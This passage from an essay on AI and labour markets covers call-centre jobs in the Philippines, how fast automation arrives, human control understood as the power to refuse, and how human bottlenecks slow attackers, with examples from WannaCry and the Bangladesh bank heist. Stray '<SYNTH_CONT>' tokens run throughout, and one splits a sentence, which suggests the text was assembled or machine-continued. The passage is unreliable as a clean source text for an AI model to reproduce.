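Most of those who leave don't move up. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success or software and data work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

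Reports from the Philippine industry are more positive. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites industry figures showing that contact centres and related business services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) covers the press conference where the trade association credited AI with helping. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who says of the industry that AI "is fueling its expansion".

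Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total includes work such as healthcare administration and covers 2025, while Revelio's decline was steepest in its latest quarter. Work can also move to the Philippines from rich countries even as the world total shrinks. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that Philippine export revenue is still rising but job growth is weakening. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million people to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan sees the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic target, since the old one required growth of 9.6% a year and the industry grew 3.7% in 2025.

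As he also notes, industry totals can't show how many people firms would have hired without AI. A study published in 2025 found that an AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. As a rough estimate, if every call centre had such an assistant and customers had the same number of problems, the industry would need 13% fewer staff. The actual fall was 5.3%, less than half of that, so either many call centres aren't using AI much or demand has grown.

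Human steps seem to protect people who already have jobs better than those looking for one. A fall of 5.3% in under three years is about 2% a year, and call centres lose far more staff than that through ordinary turnover, so they can shrink just by hiring less. Punongbayan describes a Stanford study of American payroll data that fits this pattern. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, largely because of weaker hiring, though the study presents its results as descriptive. New agents used to learn on the simple calls that AI handles best, so a firm that keeps people only for difficult customers will eventually have to train them some other way.

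Rules can also protect jobs in one country by taking them from another. For example, the Keep Call Centers in America bill would let callers ask for an agent in the United States, which would move work from people in Manila to people in Texas.

### Time to adapt

A human step that lasts only twenty years can still make the change much less painful. Suppose an occupation has to shrink by 60%. Over thirty years that means 3% a year, about the rate at which people retire, so hardly anyone needs to be dismissed. Over five years it means almost 17% a year, and most of those who leave will be dismissed in mid-career.

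This works only if the decline is gradual. Restrepo describes two ways of reaching full automation. If computing power is scarce, each task is automated slowly as computing gets cheaper, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but AI can't yet do the task, firms switch all at once when it can, and wages can jump. A human step that remains only because AI can't yet do it delays the change but doesn't make it more gradual. The workers' pay may even rise until shortly before they are replaced, giving them little warning that they need to retrain. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because tasks differ so much in the computing power they need.

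Governments also have to use the time. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a statement by economists who want action now. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, said that AI's capabilities "are advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications". Daron Acemoglu, whose low forecasts for AI and productivity have puzzled Brynjolfsson, also signed it. Jones expects the transformation to take decades and wants rich countries to use that time to address inequality and safety. He estimates that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year on safety alone. If Raposo is right about the AI Act, the EU has just given itself 16 more months without deciding how to use them.

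### Human control

Human control over AI depends on whether a person can refuse, and has little to do with how many people have jobs. A single officer at the partner bank can stop a release, while ten thousand musicians with secure jobs have no say over what AI does.

Restrepo counts decision making, national security and policing as bottleneck work, which AI takes over in his model because growth depends on it. Concerts and perhaps courts can stay human. This is worrying because it means that some of the greatest economic rewards come from removing the human steps that give people power over governments and companies. His model has no voters or parliaments, so this is a claim about incentives, not a forecast. But it suggests that human control will last only where people deliberately keep it.

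Workers also have informal control because others depend on them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and nurses can strike. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a fully automated economy "we would not be missed". Thompson and colleagues fear that the owners of AI firms could gain overwhelming political power. If they did, workers would have no guarantee of still being paid what they contribute, and even the modest wages Restrepo describes would be in doubt.

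Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, with people making every decision, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. Petrov and the crew had only minutes to decide. One argument for human control over weapons is accountability. Another is that a thousand copies of one AI system might all make the same mistake at the same moment, which a thousand officers won't.

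### Whether human steps slow attackers too

Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its harms, because people have to get every essential step right to build something but only have to break one to do damage. He gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The formula for total output shows how lopsided this is when, for example, an essential input such as payment processing has a cost share of 5% and σ is 0.3.

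| Change in the input | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Becomes unlimited | +2.2% |
| Doubles | +1.8% |
| Falls by half | −7.6% |
| Falls by 90% | −65% |

AI could add at most about 2% by perfecting payments, while an attack that stopped most of them for a long time might come close to a catastrophe. A short outage would do less harm, since shops would take cash and people would pay later.

Many human bottlenecks restrain attackers less than everybody else. A criminal needs no approval from lawyers or a partner bank, has no customers to consult, and doesn't run clinical trials, while the people repairing the damage do need approvals. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt about a third of English hospital trusts. The hospitals it infected hadn't installed the fix or were running software too old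 to receive it. If AI cuts the time to write an attack from weeks to hours, and hospitals still take two months to test and approve a fix, the human steps help the attacker. Organisations can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to install emergency fixes without the usual sign-offs.

A human step slows attackers if they have to pass through it. In February 2016 hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent orders to transfer $951 million from its account in New York. Bank staff there held most of the orders for review, partly because an address happened to contain a word on a sanctions list. A bank handling another transfer questioned a misspelt name, which saved $20 million. The thieves got away with $81 million, and they also exploited the banks' reliance on human steps. They struck just before the weekend in Bangladesh, so questions from New York went unanswered,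 and the money reached Manila over a public holiday, when nobody was at work to stop it.

Physical tasks also hold back attackers. Designing a dangerous virus may become computer work, but somebody still has to grow it, which takes equipment, materials and laboratory skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it harmed nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. AI could prevent such a mistake by giving better advice, and the lung-ultrasound trial shows how much people without a specialist's training can do with good instructions. Robots that could do laboratory work for anyone who rented them would remove more of this protection. Companies that make DNA to order can add a human step by having someone investigate suspicious orders, which would delay a few legitimate researchers by a day or two.
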